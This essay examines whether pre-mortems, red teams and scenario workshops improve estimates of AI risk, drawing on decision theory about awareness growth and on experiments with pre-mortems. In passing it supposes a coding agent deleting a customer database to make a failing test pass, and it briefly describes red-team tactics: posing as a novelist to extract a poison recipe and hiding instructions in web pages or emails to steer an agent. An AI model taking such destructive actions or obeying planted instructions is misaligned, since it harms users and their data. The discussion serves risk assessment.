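# Whether pre-mortems, red teams and scenario workshops improve estimates of AI risk

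## What the three exercises are and what they are supposed to improve

Pre-mortems, red teams and scenario workshops are structured exercises for finding possible failures that ordinary planning has missed. In a pre-mortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. A red team is a group that attacks a plan, judgement or system to find its weaknesses. In a scenario workshop, participants describe several possible futures in detail and work through each one. The exercises developed in project management, the military and the oil industry, and people who worry about artificial intelligence now use them too.

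The exercises might improve an estimate of risk, such as the probability that an AI system will cause a serious accident within a year of its release. Suppose a team lists ten ways a system could fail and puts the risk at 5%, then holds one of these exercises and extends the list to twenty. The new entries might include the failure that would actually have occurred, or they might only reword the old ones. The team might raise its estimate to 10%, partly because people tend to judge an event more probable once someone spells out its component cases. Or it might keep the estimate at 5%, reasoning that this figure already allowed for causes it had not thought of. The length of the list is not enough to tell which estimate is more accurate.

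### The pre-mortem

The American psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem more than thirty years ago. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described a typical session:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic.
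4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they go on, with a different reason each time, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein gave two reasons to expect this to work better than asking a meeting for its concerns. The first is prospective hindsight, in which participants assume the project has failed and explain why, instead of speculating about what might go wrong. He credited it with a 30% gain in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but the 1989 experiment he cited doesn't support so strong a claim. The second is social. Because the leader has already declared the project a failure, participants can explain what went wrong without being disloyal. In one session, on software for planning military air campaigns, a man who had been silent throughout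 a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

At a class in 2022, Patty McDermott of the American research organisation MITRE watched Klein demonstrate that people can keep their doubts to themselves in a group. He showed the audience an agenda and asked for comments, but nobody offered any. When he asked who had privately questioned it, people all over the room raised their hands.

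The details of a pre-mortem vary. The US National Weather Service handout *The Pre-Mortem* condenses an earlier version, in which the leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball that shows the fiasco but not its cause. The team deals with its two or three most serious worries first and rereads the list every three or four months. McDermott recommends a session of under thirty minutes that ends with each person writing down what they could do to make a fiasco less likely.

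A company about to release an AI coding agent might run a pre-mortem by asking its staff to imagine that six months have passed and the product has been a disaster, then write down why. An engineer might write that the agent deleted a customer's database while trying to make a failing test pass. Someone from customer support might write that users switched off the confirmation prompts because they found them tiresome. Everyone writes before anyone speaks because some reasons, like the second, come from talking to customers and need no technical insight.

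### The red team

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to the war games of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, which used blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s, and in 2005 the US Army opened a school for red teamers at Fort Leavenworth.

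A red team usually works under a charter from an organisation's leaders, who decide what it may attack. If the target is a plan, the team first writes down the plan's assumptions. The *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the Army's school, tells the team to ask whether each assumption must be true, what could undermine it, and how the conclusion would change if it were false. If the target is a system, the team tries to break it. In larger exercises a separate group coordinates the activity. The *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) calls this group the white cell. The people responsible for the plan or system then have to act on the findings. Majumdar et al. want them to rank the problems, fix the serious ones and check that the fixes have not created new ones, and they regard red teaming without this follow-up as a performance.

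In most AI red teaming, testers try to break the system. They talk to a language model and try to make it behave incorrectly or harmfully. One tester might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic recipe for a poison, while another hides an instruction in a web page that the model will read. The testers log what works, the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, and the testers try again. The results show which attacks work, but not how often anyone will attempt them or how much harm would follow, and a probability of harm depends on both.

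The list may also be lopsided. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), current red teaming tends to cover a narrow set of AI risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have already caused a public controversy. Before anyone develops the model, Majumdar and colleagues would run a pre-mortem and ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

The pre-mortem also overlaps with red teaming. Klein said the two differ because red teams are expensive and made up of outsiders, but the Army's handbook includes the pre-mortem among the red teamer's tools. The handbook's rules for the listing stage are that more ideas are better, that nobody may filter or evaluate them, and that they need not be sensible. These rules are reasonable for getting people to talk, but they make the length of the list a poor guide to its worth.

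### The scenario workshop

Scenario planning grew out of American defence thinking of the late 1940s and the 1950s, and the futurist Herman Kahn made it known to business. Royal Dutch/Shell adopted it around 1970. Wack (1985), who directed the work there, described it in *Scenarios*. At Shell's French company, he and his colleagues built four scenarios by combining the possible answers to two questions: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would liberalise its oil market.

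Many workshops still follow that pattern. The participants choose a question and a date, list the forces that bear on it and pick two important uncertainties. They combine two possible outcomes of each to get four futures, write a story for each future and ask how their current plans would fare in it. They may also agree on signposts, which are events that would indicate which future was arriving. For example, a government office thinking about AI in 2035 could ask whether a few or many companies will be able to build the strongest systems, and whether those systems will have little or much freedom to act without human approval. In the future with many companies and much freedom, its staff might notice that no single firm could switch off a system that had gone wrong.

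Wack thought little of scenarios that merely combine obvious uncertainties. Shell's managers looked at an early set and found nothing in it to act on. He valued the study that such a set prompted, especially separating what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the cities downstream within days. The planners went on to study each oil-producing country's interests and concluded that Iran, whose reserves were running down, would come to prefer higher prices to higher output.

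He did not offer any of this as a way to forecast better. He thought the search for better forecasts was a mistake, and that the purpose of the first scenarios was understanding. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise wrote that Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future". By that standard, a workshop could succeed without changing any probability estimate. It could also fail by that standard, and strategy+business reported the complaint that the method had shrunk to a three- or four-day event, after which people return to business as usual.

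### New facts and new possibilities

All three exercises are meant to make people think of things they had overlooked, and this differs from learning a fact. A team that has considered whether its coding agent might leak customer data, and has given this a 3% chance, can run a test and revise the figure. The standard rule for doing so is conditionalisation. On learning evidence E, one's new probability for any claim A becomes the old probability of A given E:

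p_new(A) = p_old(A | E) = p_old(A and E) / p_old(E)

The rule applies only if the team had already given probabilities to E and A. If nobody had imagined that a stranger could steer the agent by hiding instructions in an email, the team had no old probability to revise. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, therefore divides a person's state of belief into the propositions she entertains and her confidence in each.

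Awareness expansion is a change in that set. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who has forgotten a familiar danger is therefore unaware of it, as is someone who lacks the concept. Their example is a tenant deciding whether to rent or buy, who has considered only whether her landlord will raise the rent. Realising that he might sell the flat adds a possibility outside the existing ones, while realising that interest rates might rise splits the existing ones into finer cases. In Klein's laptop story, the silent team member learned nothing about the algorithm by speaking up, but he expanded the awareness of any colleagues who had never considered the laptops.

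The two kinds of change are hard to separate in practice. Someone who notices a new danger also learns that she used to be unaware of it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that she may also have taken in other information by the time anyone can ask for her new beliefs.

A person who suspects that her list of causes is incomplete can reserve some probability for "some other cause", which philosophers call the catch-all. Suppose the team's 5% consisted of 3% for its ten named causes and 2% for the catch-all, treating the causes as mutually exclusive so that the figures add up. If the team assigns the ten new causes 1.5% between them and takes all of it from the catch-all, the total remains 5%. Without a catch-all, the same discovery would raise the total. It is hard to decide how large the catch-all should be, because it covers causes that nobody on the team has identified. Several of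 the philosophers whom de Canson discusses conclude that there is no principled way to set its size, but she rejects their case against using catch-alls.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Whether a change in an estimate is an improvement depends on what then happens. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten occurs. Another is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that weather forecasters could not beat by stating anything other than their honest view. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, one takes the difference between each forecast and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares it, and averages over all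 the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier summed over both the event and its absence, so his own scale ran to 2.)

Suppose a team reviews ten AI products and estimates that each has a 30% chance of a serious failure within a year. If one product fails, the team's score is (0.7² + 9 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.13. The scores for other cases are below.

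| Stated chance of failure | Score if 1 of 10 fails | Score if 5 of 10 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the team then holds a pre-mortem for each product and raises its estimated chance of failure from 30% to 50%. If five products fail, its error score improves from 0.29 to 0.25. If only one fails, the original estimate was already too pessimistic, and the pre-mortem nearly doubles the team's error. The team's confidence in the products falls by the same amount in both cases, so that drop alone doesn't show whether its estimates improved.

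Forecasters can be overconfident or underconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found that its analysts were underconfident. Moving their probabilities closer to 0 and 1 cut the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Some of the difference between the two studies may arise because Friedman's officials answered survey questions from intuition, while the Canadian forecasts came from finished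 reports. A technique that makes people less confident would have improved the officials' estimates and worsened the Canadian analysts' forecasts.

"Confidence" is also ambiguous. In studies of pre-mortems it generally means belief that a plan will succeed, while Friedman means certainty in a judgement, whatever the judgement is. A team that lowers its estimate of its plan's chance of success from 90% to 70% has become less confident in both senses, but a team that goes from 30% to 10% has become less confident in the plan and more certain that it will fail.

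Accuracy also depends on discrimination, the separate skill of telling dangerous cases from safe ones. In the table, a team that says 10% for every product when one in ten fails is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which products are more likely to fail. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination.

### Five outcomes a study may measure

A claim that one of these exercises "works" can refer to any of five results:

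1. Number of causes: how many distinct failure causes people name.
2. Quality of causes: whether those causes are plausible, important or specific, in the opinion of expert judges or by comparison with what later went wrong.
3. Confidence: how far people's belief in the plan, or their certainty about a judgement, rises or falls.
4. Accuracy of probabilities: whether the stated probabilities come closer to what happens, as measured by calibration or the Brier score.
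5. Quality of the resulting plan: whether the people in charge change it, and whether the changes make failure less likely or less costly.

Researchers have tended to measure one or two of these at a time. *The premortem*, a short review of the evidence, includes a 1989 experiment in which researchers counted reasons without assessing their quality. In a 2010 experiment, researchers tracked students' confidence in a plan for an influenza outbreak. In a 2016 experiment, a panel of experts rated the risks that teams identified and the changes they proposed. None of the three compared estimated probabilities with actual outcomes.

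Improving a plan also makes the accuracy of risk estimates harder to measure. When Klein's software team replaced its slow algorithm, the project became less likely to fail. A team in that position could put the risk at 40% before the session and 15% after it and be right both times, because the estimates are for different plans. To test whether the exercise improved the team's judgement, a researcher would have to hold the plan fixed and score both estimates against the same outcome.

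## Theory: how far a newly noticed failure cause should move an estimate

A team that leaves its plan unchanged after a pre-mortem still has to decide whether the new failure causes should change its risk estimate. Conditionalisation cannot settle this for a cause that nobody had considered. Philosophers have discussed a version of this problem since the 1980s, when they asked how far to believe a newly invented scientific theory. Most of the disagreement is about which other possibilities should lose probability to the new cause.

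### Reverse Bayesianism

The best-known rule comes from two economists. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that when someone notices a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. For any two old possibilities A and B that cannot both happen:

p_new(A) / p_new(B) = p_old(A) / p_old(B)

When people learn a fact in the ordinary way, they rule out some possibilities and raise the probabilities of the rest by the same factor. Under reverse Bayesianism, people who notice a new possibility assign it some probability and reduce the probability of every old one by the same fraction.

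Suppose a team gives cause A 4%, cause B 6% and success 90%, treating the three as mutually exclusive. It then notices cause C and gives it 5%. That leaves 95% for the original three, so each shrinks to 95% of its former probability.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 4% | 3.8% |
| Cause B | 6% | 5.7% |
| Cause C | not considered | 5% |
| Success | 90% | 85.5% |
| Total failure | 10% | 14.5% |

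The total rises by 4.5 points, since C takes the other half-point from A and B.

Karni and Vierø derived the rule from assumptions about choice, mainly that noticing a new outcome should not change how a person ranks two options that differ only in situations that person had already considered. The team might prefer one backup supplier to another because of how the two would cope with A and B. If both would cope equally well with C, noticing C gives the team no reason to switch. If all such preferences stay the same, the relative probabilities behind them also stay the same.

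The rule does not determine how probable C is. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory also takes a person's starting probabilities as given. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little help to a team leaving a pre-mortem, because the team is unsure of the 5% itself. If the team had given C 20%, its total would have risen to 28%.

A discovery can also lower the total probability of failure. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later allowed for discoveries that rule out old possibilities. While working out how C could happen, the team might realise that A is impossible. If it then gives C a probability of 3% and keeps the old ratio of B to success, the total falls from 10% to about 9%.

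### The catch-all and the sense of ignorance

When discoveries rule nothing out, the original rule can only raise the total. Ten new causes, each given a 5% probability when noticed, would take the team's estimate from 10% to 46%. A sensible team would start to expect more causes long before the tenth. In the original model, people never form that expectation because they always take their current list to be complete.

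Another forecaster gives cause A 4%, cause B 6%, "some other cause" 5% and success 85%, so her total probability of failure is 15%. When she notices cause C and gives it 3%, she can take all of it from "some other cause", which drops to 2%, and her total stays at 15%.

She need not take it all from there, however. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) added an outcome called "none of the above" to their model to study how its probability changes after a discovery. They were writing about unknown consequences of an action, such as the side effects of a new drug, but the same method applies to failure causes. A person's sense of ignorance, meaning the probability she gives to something she cannot yet describe, may shrink, stay the same or grow. It shrank as explorers mapped the Earth, because each new region left fewer to find. It could grow after the discovery of the structure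 of DNA, which answered some questions but raised so many others that scientists could conclude they had known less than they thought.

For the forecaster, the three reactions lead to different totals:

| | Before | Ignorance shrinks | Ignorance unchanged | Ignorance grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 4% | 4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Cause B | 6% | 6% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Cause C | not considered | 3% | 3% | 3% |
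| Some other cause | 5% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Success | 85% | 85% | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| Total failure | 15% | 15% | 17.7% | 19.5% |

A catch-all therefore doesn't guarantee that the total will stay the same, because the way C was found is evidence of how complete the list was. If a team searches for an afternoon and finds only one obscure danger, it has some reason to think its list was nearly complete. But if a newcomer names a serious and obvious danger in the first minute, the team should suspect that it drew up the list carelessly and that more is missing.

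People can hold a catch-all without writing one down. In an example from Karni and Vierø, a patient would bet that a new drug is more likely to work than the old one, since it did better in trials, but she still takes the old one. Her choice makes sense if she gives some weight to side effects that nobody can yet name. A manager who rates a new AI system as safer than the old one on every listed danger, but still won't release it, may be reasoning the same way.

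Some philosophers doubt that a catch-all makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that to understand "everything else", a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, including those she cannot articulate. They accept that people may have such beliefs, but say it isn't clear that rationality requires them. De Canson holds that standard Bayesian theory handles growing awareness well, including the catch-all, because every discovery splits up a possibility that the theory already covered. The worry about meaning is weaker for a risk estimate than for a scientific theory, because "it fails for a reason that isn't on our list" is clear enough to bet on as long as the team has agreed on what counts as failure.

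### Discoveries that change the old ratios

Both of Karni and Vierø's models keep the probability ratios among the old, fully described possibilities fixed. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is often a mistake. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you hadn't considered. The suggestion makes an affair less likely, both overall and relative to the old possibility that the two are simply warm friends, so the ratio between two old possibilities changes without anyone being irrational.

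They make the same point about discoveries that only subdivide possibilities you already knew about. In their example, you are wondering whether tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. You then realise that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film in easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

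The same can happen with a coding agent's failure causes. Suppose a team has considered that the agent might delete a customer's database or leak customer data. The team then notices that a stranger could steer the agent by hiding instructions in an email. Attackers have more to gain from stealing data than from deleting it, so the team should raise its estimate of the probability of a leak relative to that of a deletion.

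Defenders of the rule can argue that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once someone has thought of the surprise party, so no ratio between the probabilities of old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this saves the rule but removes most of its content. Defenders can also blame the film-goer's change of mind on sloppy reasoning, since she already knew what the owner was like. But until she thought of language difficulty, she was missing a step in the inference.

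In the more promising reply, the person first assigns some probability to the new possibility, keeping the ratios among the old probabilities fixed, and then revises those ratios as if she had learned something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the revision. They accept that the ratios should stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. That makes reverse Bayesianism a reasonable default, which a team should drop when it can explain why the new cause makes one old possibility more credible than another.

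### Adding to the total or dividing it

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a problem that bears on the total. A guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. Bob is a tenant and his landlord lives there too, so she gives each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. The chance that the singer is a tenant is also 50%. She then realises there may be another tenant. If every old ratio stays fixed, the landlord must remain as likely as Bob and also as likely as "a tenant", which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. The natural solution is to keep the landlord and Bob equal, at perhaps 40% each, and give the other tenant 20%, which raises the chance that a tenant is singing to 60%.

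Now suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 50% and the lion 50%. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side instead. The formal structure is the same as before, but here Stonehenge's probability should come only from the lion's, so that tails stays at 50%. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will give the right answer in both cases.

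A risk estimate can resemble either case, depending on how the team reached it. Suppose the team puts the chance of a data leak at 4% because one in twenty-five comparable products leaked data in its first year. That record covers every route for a leak, so a newly noticed route only divides the 4%, as Stonehenge divides tails. If the team reached 4% by studying the only route it knew about, a second route adds to the figure, as the other tenant does. A good search should therefore tend to raise estimates built up item by item and leave unchanged those taken from a track record, which a new kind of AI system may not have.

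Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they are not consciously considering, and that their surprise reveals these attitudes. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would hardly be surprised to meet another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed in the small flat would be astonished. A team can likewise ask how surprised its members would have been to see the system fail from a newly noticed cause. If nobody would have been astonished, the cause deserves more than a token probability.

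Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replied to Mahtani by separating two tasks. A person first works out her new set of possibilities, then extends her probabilities to it. On this view, reverse Bayesianism is a proposal about the second task, and Mahtani's cases show that philosophers need an account of the first before they can state reverse Bayesianism properly. In practice, a team would have to decide whether C is a new entry or part of an old one before changing any numbers.

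The way a list divides up the possibilities can affect the probabilities a person gives them. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, imagines someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and gives liberal, centrist and conservative a third each. On learning that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, she might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises the chance that Jan is some kind of liberal from a third to a half. The same reasoning would be dangerous in a risk assessment, because someone who began with "failure" and "success" at 50% each, then split failure into nine causes and gave each cause the same probability as success, would arrive at a 90% chance of failure without learning anything about the plan. Support theory, which describes how people do judge probabilities rather than how they should,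 includes a milder version of this effect.

Pettigrew also applied six arguments for conditionalisation to growing awareness. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but when a person notices a new possibility, her old probabilities place no constraint on her new ones, a modest constraint or an implausibly strict one, depending on the argument. He concludes that rationality limits our response to a new possibility much less tightly than our response to new evidence. Two careful teams could therefore notice the same cause and reach different overall estimates, and theory alone might not show that either had made a mistake.

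### What a deliberate search adds to the evidence

In most of these examples the new possibility simply comes to mind. A pre-mortem or a red team goes looking for it, so the result has to be weighed against what the same search would have found in a sound plan. Bayes' rule in its odds form makes the comparison explicit:

odds of danger after the result = odds before × P(result if dangerous) / P(result if sound)

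The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a search would produce the same result whether the plan was dangerous or sound, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

A pre-mortem comes close to this, because imaginative people can think of reasons why almost any plan would fail. Suppose one plan in ten is dangerous, meaning that it will end in serious failure, and the rest are sound. Suppose also that sessions produce an average of 12 causes of failure for dangerous plans and 10 for sound ones, and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of separate events. The likelihood ratio for a session that produces k causes is then (12/10)^k × e^−2.

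| Causes found | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.58 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 8.5% |
| 12 | 1.21 | 11.8% |
| 15 | 2.09 | 18.8% |

A list of 12 causes raises the estimate from 10% to only about 12%. A list of ten should lower it slightly, even if every cause was new to the team, because a sound plan usually yields ten. The team would also need to know how many causes such sessions find in plans that later succeed.

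Now suppose a red team runs a test that exposes a flaw in 50% of dangerous systems and in 5% of sound ones. If it finds a flaw, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the estimated probability that the system is dangerous rises from 10% to about 53%. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.50/0.95, and the estimate falls to about 5.5%. Finding a flaw with this test should move the estimate more than a long list does, because the test rarely finds one in a sound system.

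The content of a pre-mortem list can matter more than its length. "A key engineer leaves" could appear on the list for any project, so it does little to distinguish dangerous plans from sound ones. The silent man in Klein's laptop story reported something he already knew about that particular plan. His colleagues had reason to change their estimate because they learned a fact as well as a new possibility. A pre-mortem can therefore supply evidence when a participant has been withholding it. Otherwise its entries are mostly suggestions about what to test.

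### Estimates that rise after every session

Some teams may find that their estimate of the risk goes up every time they hold one of these exercises. If they can predict the increase, something is wrong with their estimates.

The red team's test shows why. It will find a flaw in 9.5% of cases: half of the 10% of systems that are dangerous, plus 5% of the 90% that are sound. The average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how often each will occur, is

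0.095 × 52.6% + 0.905 × 5.5% = 10%

which is the estimate the team started with. This holds for any test and any starting probability, provided the team updates by conditionalisation. The team can still know which way its estimate will probably move. In this example the estimate falls slightly about nine times in ten and jumps on the remaining occasion. But the team cannot expect it to rise on average.

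Suppose a team knows that it always estimates the risk at 5% before a pre-mortem and 10% afterwards. If it trusts the later figure, it should have started at 10%. If it distrusts the later figure because it thinks an hour of imagining disasters makes people too pessimistic, it should stop raising its estimate. The two figures are inconsistent, but the team can only learn from outcomes which is closer to the truth.

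The argument is harder to apply when nobody could have described the new possibility beforehand. A team cannot work out in advance what it would believe if the session revealed hidden instructions in emails, because thinking about that would already make it aware of them. Steele and Stefánsson observe in their book that growth in awareness always takes people by surprise, although they can learn from experience when to expect it. Pettigrew's results also suggest caution, because some of the arguments for conditionalisation put no limit on how probabilities may change when awareness grows.

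The argument still largely holds for the total estimate of failure. Before the session, the team could not have described the particular cause, but it could have described the possibility that the session would turn up a serious cause not on its list. It also understood "the plan will fail" both before and after. If its last twenty sessions raised the estimate by four points on average, and it thinks those increases were justified, it can use that record to set the size of the catch-all and add about four points before the twenty-first. A team holding its first session has no such record, so it can more reasonably claim that an increase surprised it.

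### The value of awareness

A search for failure causes can be worthwhile even when it doesn't change the total estimate. The forecaster who moved 3 points from her catch-all to cause C still gives the original plan a 15% chance of failure. If failure would cost $100 million, her expected loss is $15 million. Now that she knows about C, she can remove it with a repair that costs $500,000. This lowers the chance of failure to 12% and her expected cost to $12.5 million, including the repair, so noticing C saves her an expected $2.5 million.

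In economics, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before deciding. Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, defined a corresponding value for becoming aware of a possibility. He proved that, under his assumptions, the two values add up to a constant, so the more a decision maker stands to gain from awareness, the less she stands to gain from information. An organisation dividing its budget between brainstorming dangers and measuring known ones shouldn't assume that both will be very valuable.

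Information can even harm someone who has overlooked something. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, considered a person who has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of and understands his options and their payoffs. He may still be worse off with more information, because he misreads what his own changing awareness reveals. A team could make a related mistake after a red-team exercise by drawing lessons only from the dangers it thought of, because it has no way to draw them from dangers it missed.

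The benefit of a search also depends on getting the new cause's probability roughly right. If C's true chance is 3%, removing C is worth $3 million. A forecaster who left a vivid session believing the chance was 10% would value the removal at $10 million, so they would willingly pay $5 million for the repair and lose $2 million on average.

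## Experiments that count the causes people name

The simplest way to test whether these exercises uncover overlooked dangers is to count the causes people name. This takes little effort, and researchers don't have to wait years to see whether a plan fails. The best-known figure in the field, the 30% gain that Klein credited to prospective hindsight, came from such a count.

### The 1989 experiment

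Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published the research behind that number in 1989 as *Back to the Future*. They asked people to explain events, and they varied whether an event lay in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. In ordinary life the two usually go together, because people know how the past turned out and don't know the future. Prospective hindsight separates them by treating a future event as settled. For a product launch, the combinations would read roughly like this:

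| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Past | The launch failed last month. Why? | The launch was last month and may have failed. Why might it have? |
| Future | It is next year and the launch has failed. Why? | The launch next year may fail. Why might it? |

Describing an event as certain affected people's explanations more than changing its date did. According to *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. Explanations were also longer when the event was certain. The leader of a pre-mortem can therefore expect most of the benefit to come from saying that the project has definitely failed, and less from asking people to imagine a crystal ball or a journey through time.

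Certainty also led people to give more reasons that described specific episodes. "The lead engineer resigned three weeks before the launch" is an episode, while "the project was short of staff" is a general condition. A planner can do more with the episode, for example by training a deputy. But the episode is less probable than the general condition, because it is one of several ways to be short of staff. If one team gives staff shortages a 5% chance of sinking the project, and another instead lists five separate episodes at 1% each, the second list is longer but covers no more of the risk.

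The date may still affect which causes come to mind. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) describes four experiments in which people imagined future events as more typical of their kind than past ones. People who imagine a future AI accident may therefore picture a typical one. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), some participants imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and others explained their own exam results at different times. The explanations shifted over time between stable causes, such as a lack of ability, and temporary ones, such as a bad night's sleep. Counting the causes people named would not have revealed either effect.

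### How a count became a claim about accuracy

Mitchell and her colleagues only counted reasons, but Klein described the result as a 30% gain in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". The word "correctly" turns a claim about quantity into one about accuracy. Suppose someone names ten reasons why a project might fail, two of which describe real dangers. With prospective hindsight the person names thirteen, a 30% gain. The number of correct reasons could stay at two or rise to as many as five, a gain of 150%, depending on how many of the three extra reasons are real.

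To support Klein's wording, researchers would have had to study events with known causes and check each reason against those causes.

Later writers repeated the claim in several forms. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) kept the word "correctly". Its successor, *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), dropped it but still claimed a 30% better ability to identify "the reasons for future outcomes", which readers will take to mean the true ones. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-services paper, cited the 1989 study as evidence that prospective hindsight "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". This version applies the gain to predicting what will happen, which is a different task from explaining it.

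Some writers draw the same unsupported conclusion without citing the number. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) suggests that a pre-mortem may both widen people's thinking and help them estimate the true risk more accurately. It may do both, but the 1989 experiment is evidence only for the wider thinking.

### Pre-mortems against brainstorming

Later experimenters did try to judge quality. In *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions*, Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) asked 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms to think of ways fraud could have occurred. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that the auditors who used a pre-mortem did better than those who brainstormed on both the number and the quality of the risks they named.

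Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, compared people's lists of risks with what had happened in a real project. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. Fifty-one used the pre-mortem and 50 used brainstorming, in randomly formed teams of four to six. After training in its technique, each team received the same plan for upgrading a torpedo. The existing weapon had a contact fuse, which sets off the explosive on impact, and the plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets it off when the torpedo comes close enough to its target. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

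A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, then scored every risk for creativity and plausibility and every recommended change for creativity and usefulness. Items that scored above 70 on both scales counted as "quality" items. The panel also looked for risks that matched the "black swans" that the people running the historical project behind the scenario had missed. Gallop and his colleagues use that term for hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic events.

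The pre-mortem teams produced more quality risks, recommended more effective changes and found more of the black swans. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the dissertation behind the article, Gallop reported that the pre-mortem did better than brainstorming in three of his hypothesis tests. The researchers also observed how often team members raised new risks, built on each other's ideas, offered a different perspective or criticised an idea. They credited the pre-mortem's success partly to the room it made for differing views.

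The experiment had 101 participants, but the team is the natural unit of comparison because teammates influence each other. Each team had four to six members, so there can have been only nine to twelve teams per technique, and one unusually gifted team could have noticeably changed the results.

The quality scores are also limited as a way to estimate risk, because a cause can be creative and plausible without being likely. Creative causes may even be less likely, since the most probable causes of failure tend to be familiar. This panel knew which events had occurred, which may have led some of its members to rate the matching risks as more plausible. A panel that had never heard of the project might have given a real black swan a low plausibility score.

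Groups can produce better ideas without producing more of them. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* describes an experiment in which audit teams brainstormed without imagining any failure. The teams had fewer ideas in total than their members had produced alone, but more good ideas about fraud, some of them new. Counting only the total would have made the sessions look harmful. The teams also rated the risk of fraud higher than their members had beforehand, especially in cases where fraud was present. This difference suggests that the auditors became better at telling fraudulent cases from honest ones, although any rise in the honest cases would have made those estimates worse.

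### What one historical case can show

Of these studies, the torpedo experiment comes closest to testing whether people named the right causes, because it compared their answers with real events. The comparison shows, as expert ratings alone could not, that people given only a plan and 45 minutes can name dangers that the project's own planners missed, and that in this case the pre-mortem teams did so more successfully.

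But a single case cannot show how often the technique works. Several black swans from one project are not independent tests, because they all come from the same technology and organisation. A team with one member who knew a lot about fuses might find most of them. Some of these experienced defence engineers might also have recognised the case. Random assignment should have spread such people across both techniques, but with so few teams, it could easily have assigned more of them to one technique than the other.

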